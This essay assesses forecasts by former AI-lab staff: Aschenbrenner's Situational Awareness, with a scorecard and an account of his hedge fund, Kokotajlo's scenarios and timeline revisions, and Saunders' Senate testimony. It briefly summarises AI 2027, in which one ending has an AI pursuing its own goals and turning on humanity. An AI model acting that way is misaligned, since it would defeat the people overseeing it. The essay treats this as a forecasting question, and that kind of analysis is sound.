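Aschenbrenner gives no probability for AGI by 2027. He calls it "strikingly plausible" in one place and says "we are on course" for it in another, and these phrases could mean anything from 30% to 80%. His definition of AGI also varies, from AI that can do an AI researcher's job to AI that can do almost any job that people do remotely.

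### From AGI to automated research

The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, is about what happens after AI can do AI research. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, assuming that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. A leading lab had a few hundred researchers in 2024. He argues that this would make progress ten times faster, not a million times, which would fit a decade of algorithmic gains, at half an order of magnitude a year, into one year. That would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. AI 2027, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, relies on the same kind of feedback loop.

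An obvious objection is that 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Aschenbrenner credits a friend, James Bradbury, with the best version of this objection. Bradbury thinks the tens of thousands of academics working on machine learning contribute little to progress at the frontier because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know what the labs have already learned. He also thinks automated researchers would waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding silly bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

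He also has to account for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. He estimates that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years while the research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If that ratio held, a hundredfold gain would let the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers, but the next hundredfold gain would require only ten times as many, so each gain would supply more than enough researchers for the next.

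This calculation assumes that researchers produced all of the efficiency gains. On Aschenbrenner's own trend, training compute also grew about a hundredfold in those four years, and some of the gains presumably came from the larger experiments it allowed. The supply of chips could not multiply within months the way the number of automated researchers could. If compute accounts for even half of the gains, his argument for a self-sustaining explosion becomes much weaker, although a large one-off acceleration could still follow.

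Aschenbrenner also allowed for a slower scenario, in which AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026/27, 3 or more in 2027/28 and 10 or more in 2028/29. METR has since tried to measure how much AI is speeding up work inside Anthropic.

### What his job added

Aschenbrenner states that everything in the series comes from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or San Francisco gossip. Someone with a duty of confidentiality would have reason to write that even if it were false, but his sources largely support the claim. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, the efficiency estimates from published research and price lists, and the test scores from public benchmarks, so an outsider could have done the same calculations.

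Aschenbrenner's prediction that models would think for longer is the part of his forecast most likely to reflect inside knowledge. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, later in 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked there while the company was presumably developing this method, and Izmailov worked on reasoning. Where Aschenbrenner complained that models don't think before they speak, he added a footnote saying that people were working on it. But the prediction also had a public basis. Jones had shown in 2021, using the board game Hex, that a smaller model with more time to think could match a larger one, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, attributes the prediction to published research on games. Working at OpenAI may still have given Aschenbrenner a useful sense of which of several published ideas to take seriously.

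He also heard a lot of informal talk in the industry. He writes that labs were planning clusters (large groups of chips that work together) that would cost $100 billion, and that people in San Francisco were asking one another where to find ten gigawatts of power. This is useful evidence of what companies intended to build, but weaker evidence of what the resulting systems would be able to do. He says a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming, and he thanks several prominent lab researchers for discussions. Because these people talk to each other so much, their agreement can't be counted as several hundred independent opinions.

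Aschenbrenner's job at OpenAI made him a well-informed analyst, but he didn't offer firsthand evidence in *Situational Awareness* that AGI was near. Readers should therefore have found it almost as persuasive if he had never worked there.

### How the predictions have done

Dubach scored the series in May 2026 and found that the predictions about technology and infrastructure had mostly come true, while the political ones mostly had not. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post written with help from AI, graded eight major predictions the following month. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade.

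The largest spending predictions are in the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, which gives cluster sizes in H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, has since forecast that SpaceX will have 10 gigawatts in 2027, a year before Aschenbrenner's trend reaches a single cluster of that size.

| Prediction | Due | Score in late 2026 | Evidence |
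|---|---|---|---|
| AI "will outpace many college graduates" | 2025/26 | Met on exams, too vague about work | The best models beat specialists with PhDs on a hard science test |
| That test, GPQA, falls | "Next generation or two" | Met | Top score rose from about 60% to 94.3% |
| Cluster of about 1 million H100-equivalents, using 1 GW and costing tens of billions of dollars | About 2026 | Broadly met | Dubach found that infrastructure predictions had mostly come true |
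| A big technology company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Missed | The highest figure in spring 2026 was about $60 billion |
| The US leaks key AGI breakthroughs to China's Communist Party | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Uncheckable | A successful theft may stay secret |
| Total AI investment exceeds $1 trillion a year | 2027 | Open | |
| Drop-in remote workers | End of 2027 | Open | |
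| AGI, in the sense of a fully automated AI researcher | End of 2027 | Open | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research in September 2026, with humans supervising |
| "Some form of government AGI project" | 2027/28 | Open, and vague | Dubach found that political predictions had mostly failed so far |
| Cluster using 10 GW and costing hundreds of billions of dollars | About 2028 | Open | SemiAnalysis expects 10 GW for SpaceX in 2027, not necessarily in one cluster |
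| Superintelligence | End of the decade | Open | |

Aschenbrenner's clearest success is his forecast for GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions so hard that PhDs from other fields scored barely above chance, even with half an hour and Google. Specialists got about 80%. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote. By May 2026, according to Dubach, GPT-5 had reached 88.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3%. It took about 18 months for models to master the test, roughly as Aschenbrenner had predicted.

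Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI with college graduates is harder to score, because he didn't say which abilities he meant by "outpace." A graduate who can't answer a single GPQA question may still be able to run a small office for a year without supervision.

He was also early to say that electricity, more than chips, would limit data centre growth. Dubach puts him about six months ahead of the headline figures from Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, and notes that waiting times for large gas turbines later reached six years.

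Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction was wrong, but by less than a factor of two. OpenAI's revenue had been doubling about every six months, and he assumed that this growth would continue and that some company would reach $10 billion a year in early 2025. He called this "very naively extrapolating". In the two-year scorecard, his other clear miss was expecting open-source models, which anyone can download, to fade as the labs kept their best ideas secret.

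Aschenbrenner's prediction about China, reported in a summary by Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), has the opposite problem from his revenue prediction. He gave a narrow window of 12 to 24 months, but the public may never learn whether the prediction came true.

His correct predictions so far are weaker evidence about AGI than they seem, because someone who expected the chips and power stations but doubted that they would produce an automated researcher would have about the same score today. The predictions that could distinguish the two views have not yet been met and are due at the end of 2027.

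### Objections to the extrapolation

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected within two months of the forecast that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Some online critics asked more bluntly what the orders of magnitude (OOMs) in the forecast measured. Aschenbrenner defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by gains in efficiency, but he has no comparable measure for unhobbling, which he admits is hard to put on the same scale, or for intelligence itself. He points out that scores on coding problems rose smoothly as compute grew a millionfold. That trend supports a forecast of higher coding scores, but it doesn't establish how many more OOMs a model needs before it can do somebody's job.

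Aschenbrenner also took seriously the risk that AI companies would run out of training text. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large web archive contained about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He wrote that there was "a very real chance things stall out", but argued that models could learn more from each page, as a student does by working through problems, and that industry insiders were optimistic. He cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said on a podcast that he guessed data would not be a blocker. This is one of the few places where Aschenbrenner's argument relies on insiders, none of whom could publish their results. They seem to have been right so far, since scores kept climbing for two years.

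Other readers doubted that chatbots would turn into useful agents so easily. Models could already take in very long documents in 2024, and this had helped less than some users expected. Aschenbrenner conceded that a model left to work alone for long would go "off the rails", but thought a modest amount of extra training might fix this. He also wrote that AI might get stuck at the level of "merely expert chatbots", a possibility that his headline forecast leaves out.

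Aschenbrenner's account of sceptics' failed predictions deserves some suspicion. He recalls that the economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, and that GPT-4 did so within about two months. He tells similar stories about Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two well-known critics of current AI. The sceptics were wrong, but he doesn't collect optimists' failed predictions with the same care, so readers can't tell whether bets on rapid progress usually win or whether he chose the ones that did.

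Part of Aschenbrenner's argument would count against him if AGI arrived much later than he predicts. He argues that spending on clusters can't keep growing tenfold every couple of years, because a trillion-dollar cluster is close to what the economy can afford. He therefore expects progress in OOMs (orders of magnitude of effective compute) to slow sharply in the early 2030s, and says that if the current expansion doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, it "might be a long way out". He would have no reason to commit himself to this if he merely meant to move the date back each year.

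### His fund

Aschenbrenner was already starting an investment firm when the essays appeared. According to the German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), his hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, began in late 2024 with about $225 million. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* put the fund's assets at $1.5 billion in 2025, after a 47% return in six months. The fund bought shares in chip, data-centre and power companies, took a stake in Anthropic, and bet against industries that AI might leave behind.

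By early July 2026, Aschenbrenner's hedge fund held about $45 billion, including borrowed money, and had reported a gain of 439% for the first half of the year. It had roughly four dollars in shares for every dollar of its own capital, so a 25% fall in prices would wipe out that capital. AI shares dropped that month, the banks demanded more collateral, and on 30 July the fund sold most of its public shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund. Some of those shares rose by 20% or more that day. The fund lost 67% in July.

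Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) reports that the fund then shrank to about $10 billion, mostly private investments. At the end of September it held $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, and smaller stakes in CleanSpark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi. It also held options to buy shares in other technology and energy companies. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) notes that all the disclosed holdings had fallen since September, but the filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them.

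This gives Aschenbrenner a much larger interest in being believed than an ordinary former employee has. When the fund was at its peak, a 1% rise in its holdings would have been worth $450 million. His audience can also move prices. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026) reports that investors search his quarterly filings for clues about the next big AI trade. He also needs investors' money. Days before the forced sale, he was asking them for fresh capital by 1 August, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. A fund manager in that position is unlikely to push back his forecast for AGI by many years in public.

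Aschenbrenner has also put a lot at risk. Someone who privately thought AI would stall would expect these investments to lose money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than essays are. He risks less than it seems, because hedge fund managers usually take a share of the profits and don't repay clients' losses. Still, he has presumably lost a great deal of money and some of his reputation, and he went back to buying AI shares within two months.

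The fund's 439% gain and 67% loss are both weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027. Its main bet was that companies would spend heavily on chips, memory and power, which they could do for years without achieving AGI. In July they were still spending, but the fund nearly collapsed because it had borrowed too much and investors doubted the returns on that spending.

*Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* quotes a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, in which Aschenbrenner blamed the borrowing and defended his view of AI. He wrote that being too early is the same as being wrong. By that standard, his AGI forecast would be wrong if AGI arrived in 2030. He also made the new claims that the large AI labs could together reach more than $1 trillion in annual revenue by the end of 2027, and that recursive self-improvement "is beginning". Anyone will be able to check the revenue figure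 then. The self-improvement claim has no threshold, and on the loose definition it was true before he wrote it.

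## Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts, before and after OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo published AI forecasts with specific dates before he joined OpenAI, and has published many more since leaving in April 2024. His record is the best documented of any former employee's. Because it covers both periods, it gives some idea of how much working at a lab improved his forecasts.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun that after graduate school in 2019 he joined AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI. In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about AI that runs from 2022 to 2026. He wrote down his best guess for 2022, assumed it was right, guessed 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year.

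Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The outcomes below come mostly from that conversation.

| Year | Main predictions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hype builds, and people begin to combine models into "bureaucracies" that work on a problem together | Broadly right |
| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within a year or so | Right about revenue: OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $2 billion a year by December |
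| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 computing operations | Close |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | Wrong: it got worse |
| 2024 | AI propaganda surges | Mostly wrong, though hard to measure |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| 2025 | Progress comes from running models for longer, in bureaucracies, more than from making them bigger | Broadly right |
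| 2025 | Agents that can use a computer emerge from training on games such as Diplomacy | Agents arrived, but companies trained them on maths, coding and web research |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally arrive | Right |
| 2026 | The internet splits into separate ideological camps, each with its own technology | Wrong |

The most systematic scoring is in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum post that covers 35 predictions for the story's first three years. It marks 19 as right, nine as ambiguous or partly right and seven as wrong. (The post's own totals are slightly off because of an addition error.) The share of fully correct predictions fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. One would expect this decline, because each year of the story builds on guesses about the year before.

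These scores are rough, and other readers might have scored some predictions differently. The scorer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The forum post lists Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among his most impressive. When Collier suggested to him that some companies had trained bigger models that year, he agreed.

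His figure for the largest training run is harder to dispute. A commenter on the post pointed out that Grok-2, a model that Elon Musk's xAI trained in 2024, used about 3 × 10^25 operations. Kokotajlo's forecast was therefore within a factor of two, though he made it three years earlier and the quantity had been growing very fast. By Goldman's standard, this is a good kind of success because he could have given many wrong answers.

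He wrote the story about a year before OpenAI hired him, so none of this drew on inside access. He told Collier that he extrapolated published trends in model size and asked what the obvious next step would be once a given technology existed. For example, a model that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself while it works, and several such models can check one another's work. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

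Luck may explain some of the essay's accuracy. If 50 people had written scenarios in 2021 and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by accident, we would expect two or three to succeed, and journalists would interview those and ignore the rest. But this selection effect can't easily explain a long series of specific technical predictions, most of them at least partly right. The essay is good evidence that Kokotajlo could forecast AI from public information.

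His skill doesn't seem to extend to politics. Nardo (2026) concluded in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the essay's technical forecasts had held up but most of its political and cultural ones had not. Dubach found the same split in Aschenbrenner's predictions. Collier also suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical projects take, such as building chip factories. Kokotajlo accepted the point about factories but rejected the general claim. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he put the actual number in the billions.

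### The scenario and the median

Kokotajlo published the scenario AI 2027 on 3 April 2025 with Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading American company early in 2027, then all AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the AI pursues its own goals and eventually turns on humanity. In the other, people keep control of it, but a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

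The authors used the same year-by-year method Kokotajlo had used in 2021, with more people and several months of work. According to their summary, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, "experience at OpenAI" and earlier forecasting successes. The experience at OpenAI was Kokotajlo's, and he had left the company a year earlier.

Many readers took the title as a prediction that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027. That was Kokotajlo's median when the authors began in the summer of 2024, meaning he thought the explosion was as likely as not to happen by then. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept the earlier year because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors'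 medians were later, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about an 80% chance that things would go more slowly.

A forecaster's most likely year for an event can easily come before her median. Suppose she gives the event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 33% in some later year or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives the event only a 35% chance of happening by the end of that year, and her median is 2028. A reader who hears "2027" and concludes that she thinks the event will probably happen by then has misunderstood her, and a title with 2027 in it makes this mistake very easy.

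A detailed story is also less likely to come true than any single claim in it. Kokotajlo told Collier that anyone who writes one will "definitely" get a lot of things wrong, but that he writes them because working through the details sometimes shows that an outcome is more or less plausible than it seemed. That is a sensible reason to write a scenario, but readers need a separate forecast, with probabilities, to know how seriously to take it.

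### Grading the first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later added that a preliminary analysis of data up to July 2026 put the figure at about 75%.

A pace of 100% means events are happening as fast as in the story, and 50% means they are happening half as fast. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October, so the pace by this measure was about 33%. The authors made many such comparisons and combined them.

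The percentage can also be turned into a date. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence at the end of that year, roughly 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing these figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029, as Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated. Using 75% instead gives about August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought such dates too early because they expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in future. After adjusting for this, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

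The predictions behind that single figure varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research, the quantity that matters most to the scenario because the intelligence explosion depends on it. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

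Forecasters who grade themselves make choices that affect the result, even if they are honest. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by combining predictions within categories first. When they weighted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They also decided which sentences in a long story counted as predictions and which were too vague to score, and they judged that most of the qualitative ones were "on pace", which is a lenient category. In their favour, they published the spreadsheet and chose the less flattering average for their headline.

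An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable, finding that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. A one-month delay over six months means progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace. But these were the scenario's easiest predictions, because they concerned products that companies were already building. Their accuracy is weak evidence about whether AI will take over research.

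### The trouble with the curve

The authors based their dates partly on METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every few months, one can estimate when it will be long enough for AI to replace programmers. The April 2025 model also allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

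Assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last makes the forecast much shorter. Suppose that AI can now do one-hour tasks, that the next doubling will take five months, and that AI will replace programmers once it can do tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That requires 11 doublings, which would take 55 months if each took five months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they would take only 34 months, and the length of tasks AI can do would become infinite after 50 months.

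Now suppose that today's models are 16 times worse and can do only four-minute tasks. The four extra doublings delay the date by 20 months at a steady rate, but by about five months on the superexponential curve. So a forecaster who adopts that curve will get an early date almost regardless of how good the models are today, and it is hard to tell from a few years of data whether the curve is right. This seems to be the most serious technical objection to the forecasting model, because the measurements affect the forecast less than they appear to.

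A widely shared graph also contained a mistake. In August 2025, tdko (2025) noted that GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability, while the superexponential line on the graph reached four hours by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo later explained that the line didn't match their model. The actual time horizon had advanced at 66% of the pace shown by the line, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model. The critic was right about the graph, and the correction is reasonable, but it's awkward that readers had spent months judging the forecast by a line that the model hadn't produced.

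Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since conceded much of the general objection. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo and his co-authors now prefer to extrapolate uplift, or how much faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, uplift is 1.5 and the gain is 0.5. Kokotajlo assumed that the gain doubles every five months, so uplift would rise from 1.5 to 2 after five months, 3 after ten and 5 after 15.

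This avoids the question of how long a task has to be, but uplift figures come largely from reports by people inside the companies, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Even the doubling time was chosen partly in deference to other researchers, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the data rather than the curve. Researchers who build tests have to choose tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. He cites figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. This record covers only a few months at one company, but it is the right kind of evidence because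 the forecast is about replacing researchers, whose work is messy.

### How the date moved

Kokotajlo has changed his forecast repeatedly. The dates aren't fully comparable because they refer to different milestones. One milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all of its human programmers. It comes before another milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher.

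| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast | Years away | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | About 3 | |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | About 3 | Revised while writing AI 2027 |
| September 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | Possible by 2029 | 3 to 4 | |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Nearly 4 | New model; progress slower than in the scenario |
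| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Just over 2 | Faster trend in time horizons; impressive new models |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even chance before 2029 | Under 2.5 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | About 1 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The September 2025 entry comes from an interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, and is less precise than a median. The January change attracted the most press coverage. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The autonomous coding date is much closer to Lifland's forecast than to Kokotajlo's, which was late 2029, so assessing an individual's record requires checking whose forecast a newspaper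 is quoting.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's reasons for the April change. He shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, citing a new version of METR's measurements and results from three new models. He also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

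The doubling time is a measurement that anyone can check, but the required horizon is a judgement about something nobody has observed, and he lowered it after seeing how well a model did. Cutting the required horizon by a factor of three removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months. On this simple calculation, the lower horizon accounts for roughly a third of the total move of about a year and a half.

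Critics say that a forecaster whose date keeps moving can never be proved wrong. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, he can say he had predicted 2028, or 2029. The criticism has some merit. The public remembers the title *AI 2027*, but later corrections reach far fewer people. Someone who warns of imminent upheaval every year also burdens everyone who acts on the warnings.

His defenders rightly reply that forecasters should revise when evidence arrives, and that it would have been stubborn to keep the same date through two years of rapid change. The table offers a way to tell honest revision from perpetual postponement. A forecaster who expects to push his date back next year should push it back now. A good forecaster's dates should therefore move unpredictably in both directions, whereas a doomsayer's stay a fixed distance ahead. During 2025 Kokotajlo's dates did look a bit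 like a doomsayer's, three or four years away each time, but in 2026 they came sharply closer.

His incentives also make honest revision the more likely explanation. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI development, and forecasting that advanced AI will arrive soon helps that cause. Yet in November 2025 he wrote on X that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, which made his forecasts easier to criticize. This is decent evidence that he reports what he believes. However, his median forecast moved by more than a year in a single quarter, and it could do so again.

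### The forecast of November 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's earlier median was about 2030. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The biggest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

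They converted this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4% in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive in the group.

One surprise like this isn't enough to show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Someone who makes 50 separate forecasts at 4% should expect two of them to come true, and people will notice those two. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, since METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times, a much smaller surprise. Outsiders can't narrow the range because, as Mother Jones reported, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

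If the estimate is roughly right, though, Kokotajlo mostly misjudged what was already happening inside Anthropic. He had made his forecast less than three months earlier, and by METR's account the faster progress dated back to October 2025. A current Anthropic employee might have known about it, but Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier and had never worked at Anthropic.

Others missed the acceleration too. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Mowshowitz argued in thezvi that forecasters should have sooner believed the people at Anthropic and OpenAI who had been saying for months that their research was speeding up.

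The AI Futures Project had considered this evidence in April. Some company researchers whom its members respected kept saying, in public and in private, that automated research was coming sooner than the group thought. The group treated this as weak evidence, since many other researchers disagreed. It reasoned that silence from the companies would have been evidence against automated coding by 2029, so these predictions were some evidence for it. In hindsight, the group probably gave too little weight to what those insiders said about how fast AI was already advancing. It is not yet known whether the insiders are right about when research will be fully automated.

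The November post includes six ways of estimating when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score | July or December 2027 |
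| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only the runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The agreement among the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods start from the same estimate of acceleration or from what Anthropic and its staff report. If those inputs are too high, most of the dates are too early.

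The last method needs particular care. The group runs its model many times with different assumptions and keeps the runs in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Fewer than 4% of the runs in Kokotajlo's version would have reached at least that speed-up, and those runs have the most extreme assumptions. When so few runs fit the facts, the model may be wrong. The group looked for the fault but could not reach strong conclusions. It also found that the date moved later when the runs had to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May as well.

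Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. A reader could reasonably go lower, because Kokotajlo's median in August was more than a year later and Naam's figures from OpenAI are evidence against the forecast. But the forecast deserves more attention than most claims by people who have left AI companies, because Kokotajlo has a long record, explains his reasoning and has admitted predicting some developments too early and others too late.

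The forecast may still be hard to score. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. No company will face that choice, so someone will have to judge what a company would have chosen. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the labs hold back in 2027, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues urge them to, nobody will be able to tell whether he was right.

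## Two dated claims that fall due in 2027: William Saunders and Jimmy Ba

Kokotajlo defines his milestones and attaches probabilities to them. Most people who leave AI companies offer only a sentence or two, perhaps with a deadline, and readers have to work out what would count as coming true. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that AGI could arrive in as little as three years. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote in February 2026 that self-improvement loops would likely "go live" within twelve months. Both deadlines fall in 2027, so there is still time to decide beforehand how to judge the claims.

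### Saunders before the Senate

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became Superalignment, and resigned in February 2024. On 17 September he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he called it "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years", though he conceded there were "still significant gaps to close".

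The words "plausible" and "could" commit him to very little, and "as little as" makes three years the early end of a range. He was clearer about what he meant by AGI. He used OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," and took it to mean systems that could act on their own for long periods and do most human jobs.

Saunders's main technical evidence came from an international computer science competition that he had spent years training for in high school. OpenAI had just announced o1, and he said that the company's systems had gone from failing to qualify for the competition to winning a gold medal, which was better than he had done. This is fair evidence that AI was getting better at programming very quickly, but it came from a public announcement made seven months after he left OpenAI. Contest problems are also short and self-contained,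 whereas his definition of AGI requires long stretches of independent work in most occupations. He didn't explain why progress on such problems meant that AI would soon be able to do that work.

The written testimony contains no probability. Saunders gave one only near the end of the hearing, when the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), Saunders replied that he had previously put the chance of a potentially catastrophic system arriving within roughly three years at 10% or more. He added that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar things, and that it was "probably going to be longer."

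So Saunders thought three years was probably too soon. His 10% also refers to a different event, since a model could help a novice make a biological weapon without being able to do most people's jobs. If he did this thinking before he resigned, his three years would end in early 2027 rather than that September.

Press coverage left out most of this. The Decoder omitted "plausible" from its headline, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, and an opinion article in TIME listed Saunders among those who thought AGI might be that close. Neither was false, but someone who read only The Decoder's headline would probably have thought he was predicting AGI for 2027.

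Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the senators that many people at the top AI companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could be one to three years away. Blumenthal had already said at the hearing that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". People who want to convey urgency tend to quote the early end of a range. Toner's account is better evidence of what insiders believed because it includes the slower estimates.

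### What the oath adds

Blumenthal had the witnesses swear to tell the truth. Under federal law, a witness who swears to something material that he doesn't believe commits perjury and can go to prison for up to five years. Saunders therefore had more to lose by lying than someone posting on X.

The threat matters most for statements about the past. Saunders testified that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Investigators could demand the company's records and question those engineers, so inventing the story would have been a serious risk. His oath is therefore a reason to believe it more readily.

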